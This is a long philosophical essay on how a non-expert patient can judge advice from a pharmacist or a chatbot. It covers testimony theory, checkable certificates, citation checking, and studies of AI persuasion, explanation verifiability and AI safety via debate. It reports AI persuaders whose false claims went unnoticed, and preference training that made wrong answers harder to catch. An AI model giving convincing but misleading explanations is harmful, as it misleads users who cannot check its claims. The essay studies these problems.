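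Lackey is right that nobody should accept what an authority says when they can see it is wrong. But Raz's argument still applies to the patient's guesses about pharmacology, which deserve little weight even as one consideration among many. She may, however, know something about herself that the pharmacist doesn't, such as that her last INR was unusually high. In that case, she would do best to mention it and ask again.

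### Whether a chatbot gives testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that these theories exclude machines through three assumptions about the speaker: that they intend to inform, that they can be held responsible for what they say, and that the hearer can trust them in a sense that goes beyond relying on them. On the last point, Freiman cites Annette Baier's argument that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance, such as relying on a bridge to hold, can only be disappointed.

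Fricker calls automated railway station announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that a passenger who discovers that an announcement is automatic may still have good grounds for believing it. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect because the railway chose what to announce and runs the trains concerned, while nobody at the chatbot's developer decided what to tell this patient about her tablets.

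The chatbot could instead be an instrument, like the device that measures her INR. That device measures one quantity, and a user can learn what its readings mean and how far off they are likely to be. A chatbot, however, produces sentences on almost any subject, and its answer to a problem can change when the wording changes slightly. *Taking It Not at Face Value (2024)* finds problems with the instrument category, and argues that testimony alone does not cover everything people do with chatbots either.

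Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states something that can be true or false, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it seems to the user much like something a person would say. These conditions may describe chatbot answers well, but a false answer can meet all three, so calling an answer AI-testimony does not justify believing it. A thesis on the same question, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers keeping the existing concept of testimony and modeling AI systems as testifiers, even though they probably lack the intentions that testimony usually requires.

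In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research set aside the dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs or intentions, because they think the systems' effects matter more for ethics and safety. They draw on the reliabilist view that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding them, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. On this view, it matters less whether an AI system has beliefs, but the patient still has to know whether she is justified in believing its answer.

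Burge's theory is the most favourable to chatbots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* reports that he later applied his account of testimony to computer-aided proof. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited (2013)*, he thinks a hearer may by default rely on both her understanding of the message and the rationality of its source. An intelligible message from a person is some sign that its source is rational. But a chatbot can write just as intelligibly when it is wrong, and it is unclear whether asking one counts as the "normal conditions" in which being told things is reliable. If it does, and the chatbot is in fact reliable, the patient might be entitled to believe what it says, and might even gain knowledge that no person in the chain possessed. But she could not tell her situation from that of someone using an unreliable chatbot, who might not be entitled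 to believe it.

Foley's theory gives her less reason to trust a chatbot. Goldman points out that Foley bases trust in others partly on trust in oneself and on their similarity to oneself. A chatbot learned from human writing, but it isn't similar to her in the way another person is, with eyes, a memory and a life among the same things. On the assurance view, the chatbot gives her no reason to believe its answer unless the company behind it accepts responsibility for that answer.

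A reductionist would want evidence that a chatbot is reliable on the kind of question being asked, just as they would for a pharmacist. Someone who treats the chatbot as an instrument would want that evidence too. The justification premise is harder to reject for a chatbot than for a person, because most of the grounds for a default right to believe people apply to chatbots weakly or not at all.

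### How far to defer to an AI system

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute between Zagzebski and Lackey to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some field, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities. The case for letting their outputs replace one's own reasons looks strong, because the gap in accuracy can be large and machines don't tire. But he thinks the usual objections also become more serious. A user impressed by a system's record may assume that it already accounts for everything she knows. Systems that select what people read can also shape the beliefs people would use to judge those systems.

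Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn the user of a mistake. This is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which can word an answer cautiously. But cautious wording helps the patient only if the chatbot is more likely to use it when its answer is wrong.

Lange's own rule is to defer to such a system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it, or if the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as weighing the output among one's other reasons, but the user simply defers when none of the four exceptions applies, so in practice his rule is close to Zagzebski's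 view with a list of exceptions.

The patient can apply only part of this rule on her own. She cannot easily find out whether anyone has validated the chatbot for questions about drug interactions, or whether it makes systematic errors about them. She can see that the pharmacist disagrees with it, but whether the pharmacist is "comparably reliable" is the question she started with. The last exception is the easiest to use, since she can give the chatbot her recent INR results and see whether its advice changes.

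Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his conditions for being authorities. He says narrow medical imaging systems come close when researchers have validated them clinically and doctors can question an odd result. A general chatbot that a patient consults at home lacks these safeguards unless someone has tested it on questions like hers and she can ask a professional about the answer.

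## Checking the parts of a claim that a novice can check

A patient who cannot find out how reliable a chatbot is can still examine what it told her. Contrary to the claim premise, this can be useful even if she lacks a pharmacist's knowledge, because people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves.

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If they try dividing by each prime number in turn, they will fail 22 times before they reach 83. They could find the answer faster by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but that takes some insight. If somebody else suggests 83 and 97, they can check the answer with a single multiplication.

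### Questions that come with a certificate

Computer scientists study this difference with a class of questions they call NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence, called a certificate, that a routine procedure can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For example, 83 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", and whoever checks it doesn't need to know how anyone found it.

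The class P contains the questions that a routine procedure can answer quickly without a certificate. All of them are also in NP. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists expect that they are not, and that some answers are harder to find than to check.

Some everyday questions resemble those in NP. A couple may spend a weekend trying to seat a hundred wedding guests so that nobody shares a table with an enemy, but they can check a proposed plan against a list of who has quarreled with whom. A tenant who hears that her lease lets the landlord enter without notice can ask to see the clause.

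The definition does not guarantee checkable evidence when the answer is no. If a wedding planner says that no seating plan will work, there may be no short piece of evidence that the couple could check. Claims that something is the best, or never happens, raise the same difficulty. A 480-kilometre route through twelve towns proves that a route under 500 kilometres exists, but not that 480 is the shortest possible.

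The evidence that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin comes from studies of patients, and somebody has to judge how good those studies are, because no routine procedure leads from them to the answer. The patient's own question is harder still, because she wants to know which of two options is safer for her, and she will see the results of only one.

Novices can sometimes check an answer they could never have produced, as a couple can with a seating plan. But they may still be unable to check many of the claims they care about. Most specialist answers mix parts a novice can check with parts they can't. For example, a chatbot's reply about warfarin might contain a reference, a calculation and some pharmacology, and the patient can check the reference and the calculation.

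### Sources, sums and repairs

The easiest thing to check is whether a source exists. If the chatbot cites a study, the patient can search for its title. Finding the study shows that the chatbot did not make it up, but wrong answers often cite real studies too.

A novice who checks a chatbot's citations would learn more from finding an invented one than from finding that they are all genuine. Suppose she starts out 75% confident in the chatbot's answer, and all the citations are genuine in 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If every citation is genuine, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. Her odds go from 3 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1, and her confidence rises only to 78%. If she finds an invented citation, the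 ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, and her confidence falls to 43%.

She can then read the source to see whether it supports the claim. If the chatbot cites the FDA's label for Bactrim, she will find that the label supports its advice. But the pharmacist could cite the 2010 study by Fischer and colleagues, which supports switching to another antibiotic. Both would have cited a real source accurately, and she would still not know which advice to follow.

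She can also check the arithmetic. If the chatbot told her to cut her weekly warfarin from 32 mg to 24 mg and called this a reduction of a quarter, she could confirm that 8 mg is a quarter of 32 mg, but not that a quarter was the right amount to cut.

A novice can see whether a program or a repair works. Hardwig believed that his car stalled because of its carburettor. If a mechanic replaces the carburettor and the stalling stops, Hardwig has good evidence that the repair worked, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right, because the mechanic may also have tightened a loose hose. A program can likewise give the right output for a bad reason. If it counts every year divisible by four as a leap year, it is correct from 1901 to 2099 but wrong about 2100, and most people using it now will not be alive to see the error. Other claims also become checkable only with time, which helps more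 with judging a source's record than with making an immediate decision.

### Citations that nobody looks up

Even people who could easily check a citation often fail to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in the federal court in Manhattan, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find them. One of the plaintiff's lawyers had tried to check whether one of the cases was real, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which said it was. That June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Anyone with access to a legal database, even someone without a law degree, could have looked up the cases there.

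Scientists neglect citations too. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers, asked an AI system twelve questions about them, and thought aloud while reading the answers for the first time. Without prompting, all ten noticed places where the system had misinterpreted their work, but only one set out to check the citations. Another noticed a mistake only because it was in their own name.

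When the researchers then gave the experts a checklist that included invented citations among other errors, several more experts found some. (Martin-Boyle and colleagues name five in their text but count eight in a table.) The system had also referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 of a paper with four tables. The researchers suggest that the experts did not know invented citations were a common fault, and that looking up references was a burden in a timed session. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, so the study gives little idea of how often current chatbots invent sources. It is better evidence of how people check. The experts concentrated on errors that take expertise to catch and mostly ignored invented citations, which a novice could have caught.

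A novice can catch invented citations without looking up every one. If three of an answer's ten citations are invented and she looks up four at random, she has an 83% chance of catching at least one, because only 35 of the 210 possible selections miss all three. If only one is invented, her chance falls to 40%.

None of these checks will show her what is missing from an answer. One of the experts worried that readers who did not know a paper would not realise when the system had left out an important section. Another asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics (components that bend light by diffraction), and the system described their properties and uses. The expert thought most of the description was true, but it did not answer the question. A novice who looked up each statement might have found nothing wrong.

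### Confirming some of the steps

Suppose a conclusion's only support is an argument with ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right independently of the others. The argument holds only if all ten steps are right, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a novice confirms four of the steps, the chance rises to 0.95⁶, or about 74%, even if she doesn't understand the other six.

But the steps she can check are probably not a fair sample. Suppose the four easy ones each have a 99% chance of being right and the six hard ones only 90%. The conclusion then has a 0.99⁴ × 0.9⁶, or about 51%, chance of being right, and confirming the easy steps raises that only to 53%. An expert who confirmed four of the hard steps instead would raise it to 78%. A novice who confirms the references and the sums in an argument about drug metabolism may likewise have gained little reason to trust its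 conclusion.

The simple calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same writer produced all ten, an error in one is a reason to doubt the others, and four correct steps are some reason to trust the rest. The novice then learns more from her checks than the calculation suggests, because she also learns something about how careful the writer is.

### Researching a chatbot's answer

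In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether non-experts can catch an AI system's mistakes by doing their own research. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw an answer written by GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. They were not allowed to use AI tools.

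Half of the participants also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written. For a question about how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, for example, the guidelines suggested looking up the words *klaku* and *krixa*, which takes only a dictionary. They also suggested checking whether a longer phrase meant "can only", which requires knowing some grammar.

Participants with the guidelines answered 73% of questions correctly and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who did about sixteen hours of research therefore did no better, on average, than they would have by accepting every answer they were shown. The guidelines may have been part of the problem, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research likely to help a non-expert.

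After their research, participants were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who stood to earn an extra $15 for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They think participants may have become more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any claim in it.

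Some of this increase may have been reasonable. A novice who confirms four of ten steps should become more confident even if, unknown to her, the seventh step is false. Participants also moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so their research was of some use. But they did not learn enough from it to tell when to overrule GPT-4.

Another ten people did the same task with web searches but no AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that novices do better without AI. Their average does count against the claim premise, if checking a claim means getting some evidence about it. However, much of what they found online was presumably other people's testimony, and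 they had to decide which of it to believe.

Finding an error can be harder than producing a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one for the same problem. A program that works on every example someone tries may still fail on one they didn't think of. Some researchers hope to overcome this difficulty by having two AI systems debate, so that each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

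### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the field where a novice has the best chance of checking a specialist's claim without another specialist's help, because she can run the proof checker Lean on a proof she cannot follow. But someone must first write the theorem and its proof in Lean's language.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error had broken. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The proof checker Lean is designed to catch errors like a wrong sign, but only about 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI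 produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

The other results still need expert readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Experts can struggle too. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the proofs that Lean had not verified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

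A formal proof also takes work to produce. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours finding its claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Translating the solution into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long as finding it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

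A novice can check a lot when every result has a formal proof, as in a smaller release from August 2026. OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, with Lean proofs of all ten. In Lean, authors write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", which anyone can confirm with a text search. A careful reader would also ask Lean to list the assumptions behind each theorem, since an author can add an unproved one as an axiom. The software company noze took much the same approach in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), writing that "on the results themselves we have no standing to say anything", but it was willing to discuss how OpenAI had guaranteed them. OpenAI also accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which is the kind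 of commitment that matters on the assurance view of testimony.

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem matches the claim made about it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizing it wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes" by mistake, the statement would be trivially true, because every such even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain unproved. Differences in convention can also mislead readers. In Lean's standard mathematical library, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what it means in a textbook.

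Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the advertised result, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof. The reader needs to understand the statement and its definitions, while Lean checks the derivation. Anyone who knows what a prime number is could spot the mistake about Goldbach's conjecture. But OpenAI's October release also includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for objects called CM abelian varieties, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A novice would have to ask a mathematician whether a formal statement matches that theorem.

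## Judging a source by its explanation and manner

A patient who cannot check the pharmacology can still notice how the pharmacist talks about it. If the pharmacist answers at once, explains clearly how an antibiotic affects warfarin and stays calm when questioned, the patient will probably conclude that the pharmacist knows the subject.

This inference works only if people who know a subject explain it more convincingly to a novice than people who don't. Suppose 90% of pharmacists who have the right answer explain it clearly and confidently, and 45% of those who have the wrong answer do too. The likelihood ratio is then 2. If the patient was 75% confident in the answer beforehand, a clear and confident explanation should raise her confidence to about 86%. If both groups explained themselves equally well, the ratio would be 1, and her confidence should stay at 75% however good the explanation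 was.

The condition probably holds for most everyday conversations, because it is hard to talk fluently about anticoagulants without knowing something about them, and a bluffer may be asked a question they can't answer. But people can learn to be convincing without learning the subject. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he used rhetoric alone to persuade patients to take their medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not (456b). Socrates gets him to agree that an orator who knows no medicine will persuade an ignorant audience better than a doctor will (459b).

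The legal scholar Scott Brewer raised a similar worry about expert witnesses. Jurors who cannot follow the science tend to go by a witness's credentials, reputation and demeanour, and Brewer pointed out that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. A lawyer choosing among qualified experts has good reason to pay more for one who impresses juries. If both sides do this, the jury will hear two impressive witnesses, and if they contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

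Chatbots weaken the cue further because they are fluent on every subject. A pharmacist asked about contract law will soon hesitate, so the listener can tell where the pharmacist's knowledge ends, but a chatbot can write as smoothly about contract law as about drugs. If 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones came with a clear explanation, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.02, and the patient's confidence should barely move from 75%.

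### What readers learn from a chatbot's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right when they read its explanation. Participants saw exam and trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader.

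In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Participants trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." But long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that may be due to chance.

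The wording affected how much people trusted an answer, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's confidence. In the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, participants estimated the reliability of the chatbot's answers more accurately, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know what to replace it with. When participants overruled the chatbot, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

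Participants also overestimated the chatbots' accuracy, but the experiment may exaggerate this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

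### Persuasion by quantity

A chatbot trying to persuade has even more to gain from length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

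The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters then practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place, but still could not match it.

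The AI system's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI system's messages to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners also did not seem to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

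In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI system's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

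People naturally take a prompt reply full of specific facts as a sign that the source knows the subject. These experiments count against judging a source that way, because listeners who heard such replies could not tell whether the facts were true. The results do not show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, since the patient's chatbot is not set up to persuade her and a policy opinion differs from a belief about a drug. Some of the models were also more accurate than the human persuaders.

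### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

An explanation is useful to a novice if it helps them judge correctly whether the answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which an explanation does this its error verifiability.

Counting how often readers judge answers correctly can hide a complete failure to catch mistakes. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a reader accepts every answer without looking at the explanations. The reader judges 90% of the answers correctly but catches none of the ten errors.

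Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four cells by whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees only the answer accepts it. For each cell, they calculate the share of answers that a reader judges correctly with the explanation. The last column of the table gives these shares for the reader who accepts everything.

| Cell | The answer is | Verdict on the answer alone | Share judged correctly by accepting everything |
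|---|---|---|---|
| FP (false positive) | wrong | accept | 0 |
| TN (true negative) | wrong | reject | 0 |
| FN (false negative) | right | reject | 1 |
| TP (true positive) | right | accept | 1 |

The balanced score is the average of the four shares:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Accepting everything scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin for each answer. A perfect score is 1. In this case, the verdicts on the answers alone must come from a different reader, because someone who accepts everything would leave the TN and FN cells empty.

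Sorting by the first verdict separates the explanation's contribution from how easy the answer was to judge without it. A reader with a low score may still be reasonable. Raz's argument about track records implies that a patient who knows little about drugs may do best to accept everything a much more accurate source says.

Zhu and colleagues also had nineteen undergraduates judge AI answers to competition maths problems, half of which were wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The difference amounts to about four judgments and could easily be chance. The students had passed a test that required them to find mistakes in AI solutions to similar problems, so they were not novices. They could judge most answers unaided, so explanations could add little. A reader who knew no mathematics might have gained more from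 the explanations, or been more easily misled by them.

For larger comparisons, the researchers used three small language models as readers and found that more accurate models often scored lower. On school arithmetic problems, OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and scored 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored only 0.569. The gap came mainly from wrong answers. Of the errors the readers missed when they saw only the answer, the explanation let them catch 47% of OLMo2-7B's but only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90% of competition problems and had the highest score of the seven models on them.

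Part of this pattern may arise because a strong model makes few errors, probably on the hardest questions, where mistakes are difficult to spot however the model explains them. But Zhu and colleagues also suspect that part of the cause is training models towards responses people prefer. After this training, one model, Tulu 3.1, rose from 66% to 82% accuracy on the arithmetic problems, but the share of its hard-to-spot errors that readers caught fell from 72% to 60%. This resembles Brewer's market for demeanour, since a developer who rewards a model for pleasing people may get convincing explanations of wrong answers along with better answers. The evidence is mixed, however, because the same model's overall score on competition problems rose slightly after the training.

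Changing the style of the explanations did not reliably help. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models tested. Making the least confident answers sound unsure rarely raised the score by more than 0.02, and hedging every answer often worked just as well. Steyvers and colleagues had better results from matching the wording to the model's confidence, but in their study the readers were people and the models' confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right.

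Adding information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out possible errors, which raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083. This did not work consistently for factual questions, so the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim. They added visible notes to the explanation wherever that model found a mistake or could not verify a claim, and scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086. A novice who reads these notes still has to decide whether to trust the model that did the checking.

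Language models are also imperfect stand-ins for human readers. When they judged the maths problems with explanations, their agreement with the students was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they judged bare answers without reasoning first, agreement was only 0.065, so the researchers had them reason before judging bare answers. Nobody compared the models with human readers on the factual questions. A model's training data may have included facts that a novice doesn't know, so the scores don't measure how many errors a patient would catch in an explanation about warfarin.

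### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For example, if an AI system says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations that researchers have tested are less useful because they show which features influenced the system's answer, and a system can reach a wrong answer for reasons that sound sensible.

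Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five results where the system's explanations enabled verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those studies people did as well without an explanation, when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations enabled verification, and they could see how each study had turned out.

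In a later, more direct comparison, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 American adults AI answers about three science news articles and asked them to judge which were correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three relevant passages from it, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
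|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. Given that 30% of the answers were wrong, the first two rows imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the whole article, 81% with the passages and only 40% with the AI explanation. The group with the AI explanation kept its overall accuracy up by accepting nearly all the right answers. It also trusted the AI system that had produced the answers more than the other groups did.

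The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided because the researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants believed that a different AI system was checking the answer and would explain whether it was correct. So the result shows what can happen when people think a model is checking an answer but it has been told to defend it. A model that really was checking the answers might have helped them more.

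The passages helped because people could compare them with the answer, as Fok and Weld would expect. But *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reported an earlier experiment in which people given retrieved passages or AI explanations were still fairly confident in their wrong judgments, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The other results mostly fit the theory too. Steyvers and colleagues found that an explanation of an exam answer is of little use to someone who can't assess its reasons. The notes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a partial exception, since they helped readers without making the claims easier to check. But a reader who trusts the stronger model enough to rely on its notes without checking the claims could ask it the question instead.

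The persuasion experiments show that an explanation has to make its claims easy enough to check that readers will do it, not just checkable in principle. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that somebody could have checked, and those claims persuaded people whether or not they were true. Someone given 37 of them in 15 minutes has no time to look them up.

An explanation also has to address the right question. Another of Fok and Weld's mazes has three exits, and the task is to find the nearest. They expect that drawing a path to one exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. The patient's question is also a comparison, so she needs to hear the case for each option. Even a sound explanation of how INR checks reduce the danger of taking co-trimoxazole would not tell her whether a different antibiotic was safer.

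## Hearing two opposed sources argue

The patient could type the pharmacist's advice into the chatbot, read its reply to the pharmacist over the phone, and continue until one of them had no more objections. She still could not assess the pharmacology, but she would see how each piece of advice stood up to criticism.

### Unanswered rebuttals

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. The patient rarely has such reasons, because most of the premises are esoteric. Even if she accepted them all, she could not tell how strongly they favoured one antibiotic over another, or what objections a specialist might raise.

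Indirect justification comes from how the speakers perform. Suppose the pharmacist offers a rebuttal to every point the chatbot makes, while the chatbot never answers the pharmacist's. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, and the patient can notice it without knowing whether any of the rebuttals is correct. The best explanation may be that the pharmacist knows more and is therefore more likely to give the right advice. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since people can rehearse those.

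A practised advocate can win an argument while being wrong. Suppose an advocate wins 90% of disputes when right and 80% when wrong. A listener who starts out 50% confident in the advocate's conclusion should be only 53% confident after a win. A loss is more informative and should lower the listener's confidence from 50% to 33%.

Chatbots are practised in this sense, since they almost always have a reply. The pharmacist has other customers and will probably stop replying first. If the patient judges the argument by counting unanswered points, the chatbot will win whether or not its advice is better.

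### A debate between two AI systems

A chatbot loses this advantage if its opponent is another chatbot. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed such debates in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems to give honest answers to questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided.

Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer of its choice. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss. Both may choose the same answer, so the rules do not force either to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

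"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems argue about where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each system disputes the other's latest point, rather than listing every merit of both places, until they reach something the judge can settle.

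A debate can also expose a mistake in a calculation that the judge could not repeat. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The second figure should be 10, so Bob challenges it and she has to split that range too. After six splits, she is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 91 is 7 × 13. For numbers up to a million, about twenty splits would be enough.

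Irving and colleagues proved more generally that a judge can settle questions in NP when a single system provides a certificate, and any question in PSPACE by hearing a debate. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is a much larger class than NP. It contains the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a board game of limited length if both players play perfectly.

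The proof also assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that requires, and that the judge is always right about the final point. If Bob had challenged Alice's correct figure for the numbers up to 50, he would have lost even though her total was wrong. If the judge had thought 91 was prime, Alice would have won. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not claim it holds for human judges, who may side with whatever they already believe.

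Their own experiment used a computer program as the judge. Two players could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 74.4% of the time when the players chose them. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the dishonest player had to commit to one wrong digit at the start and the judge chose only between the two players' digits. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, whereas a debater who uses words can make things up.

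### Flaws that neither side can find

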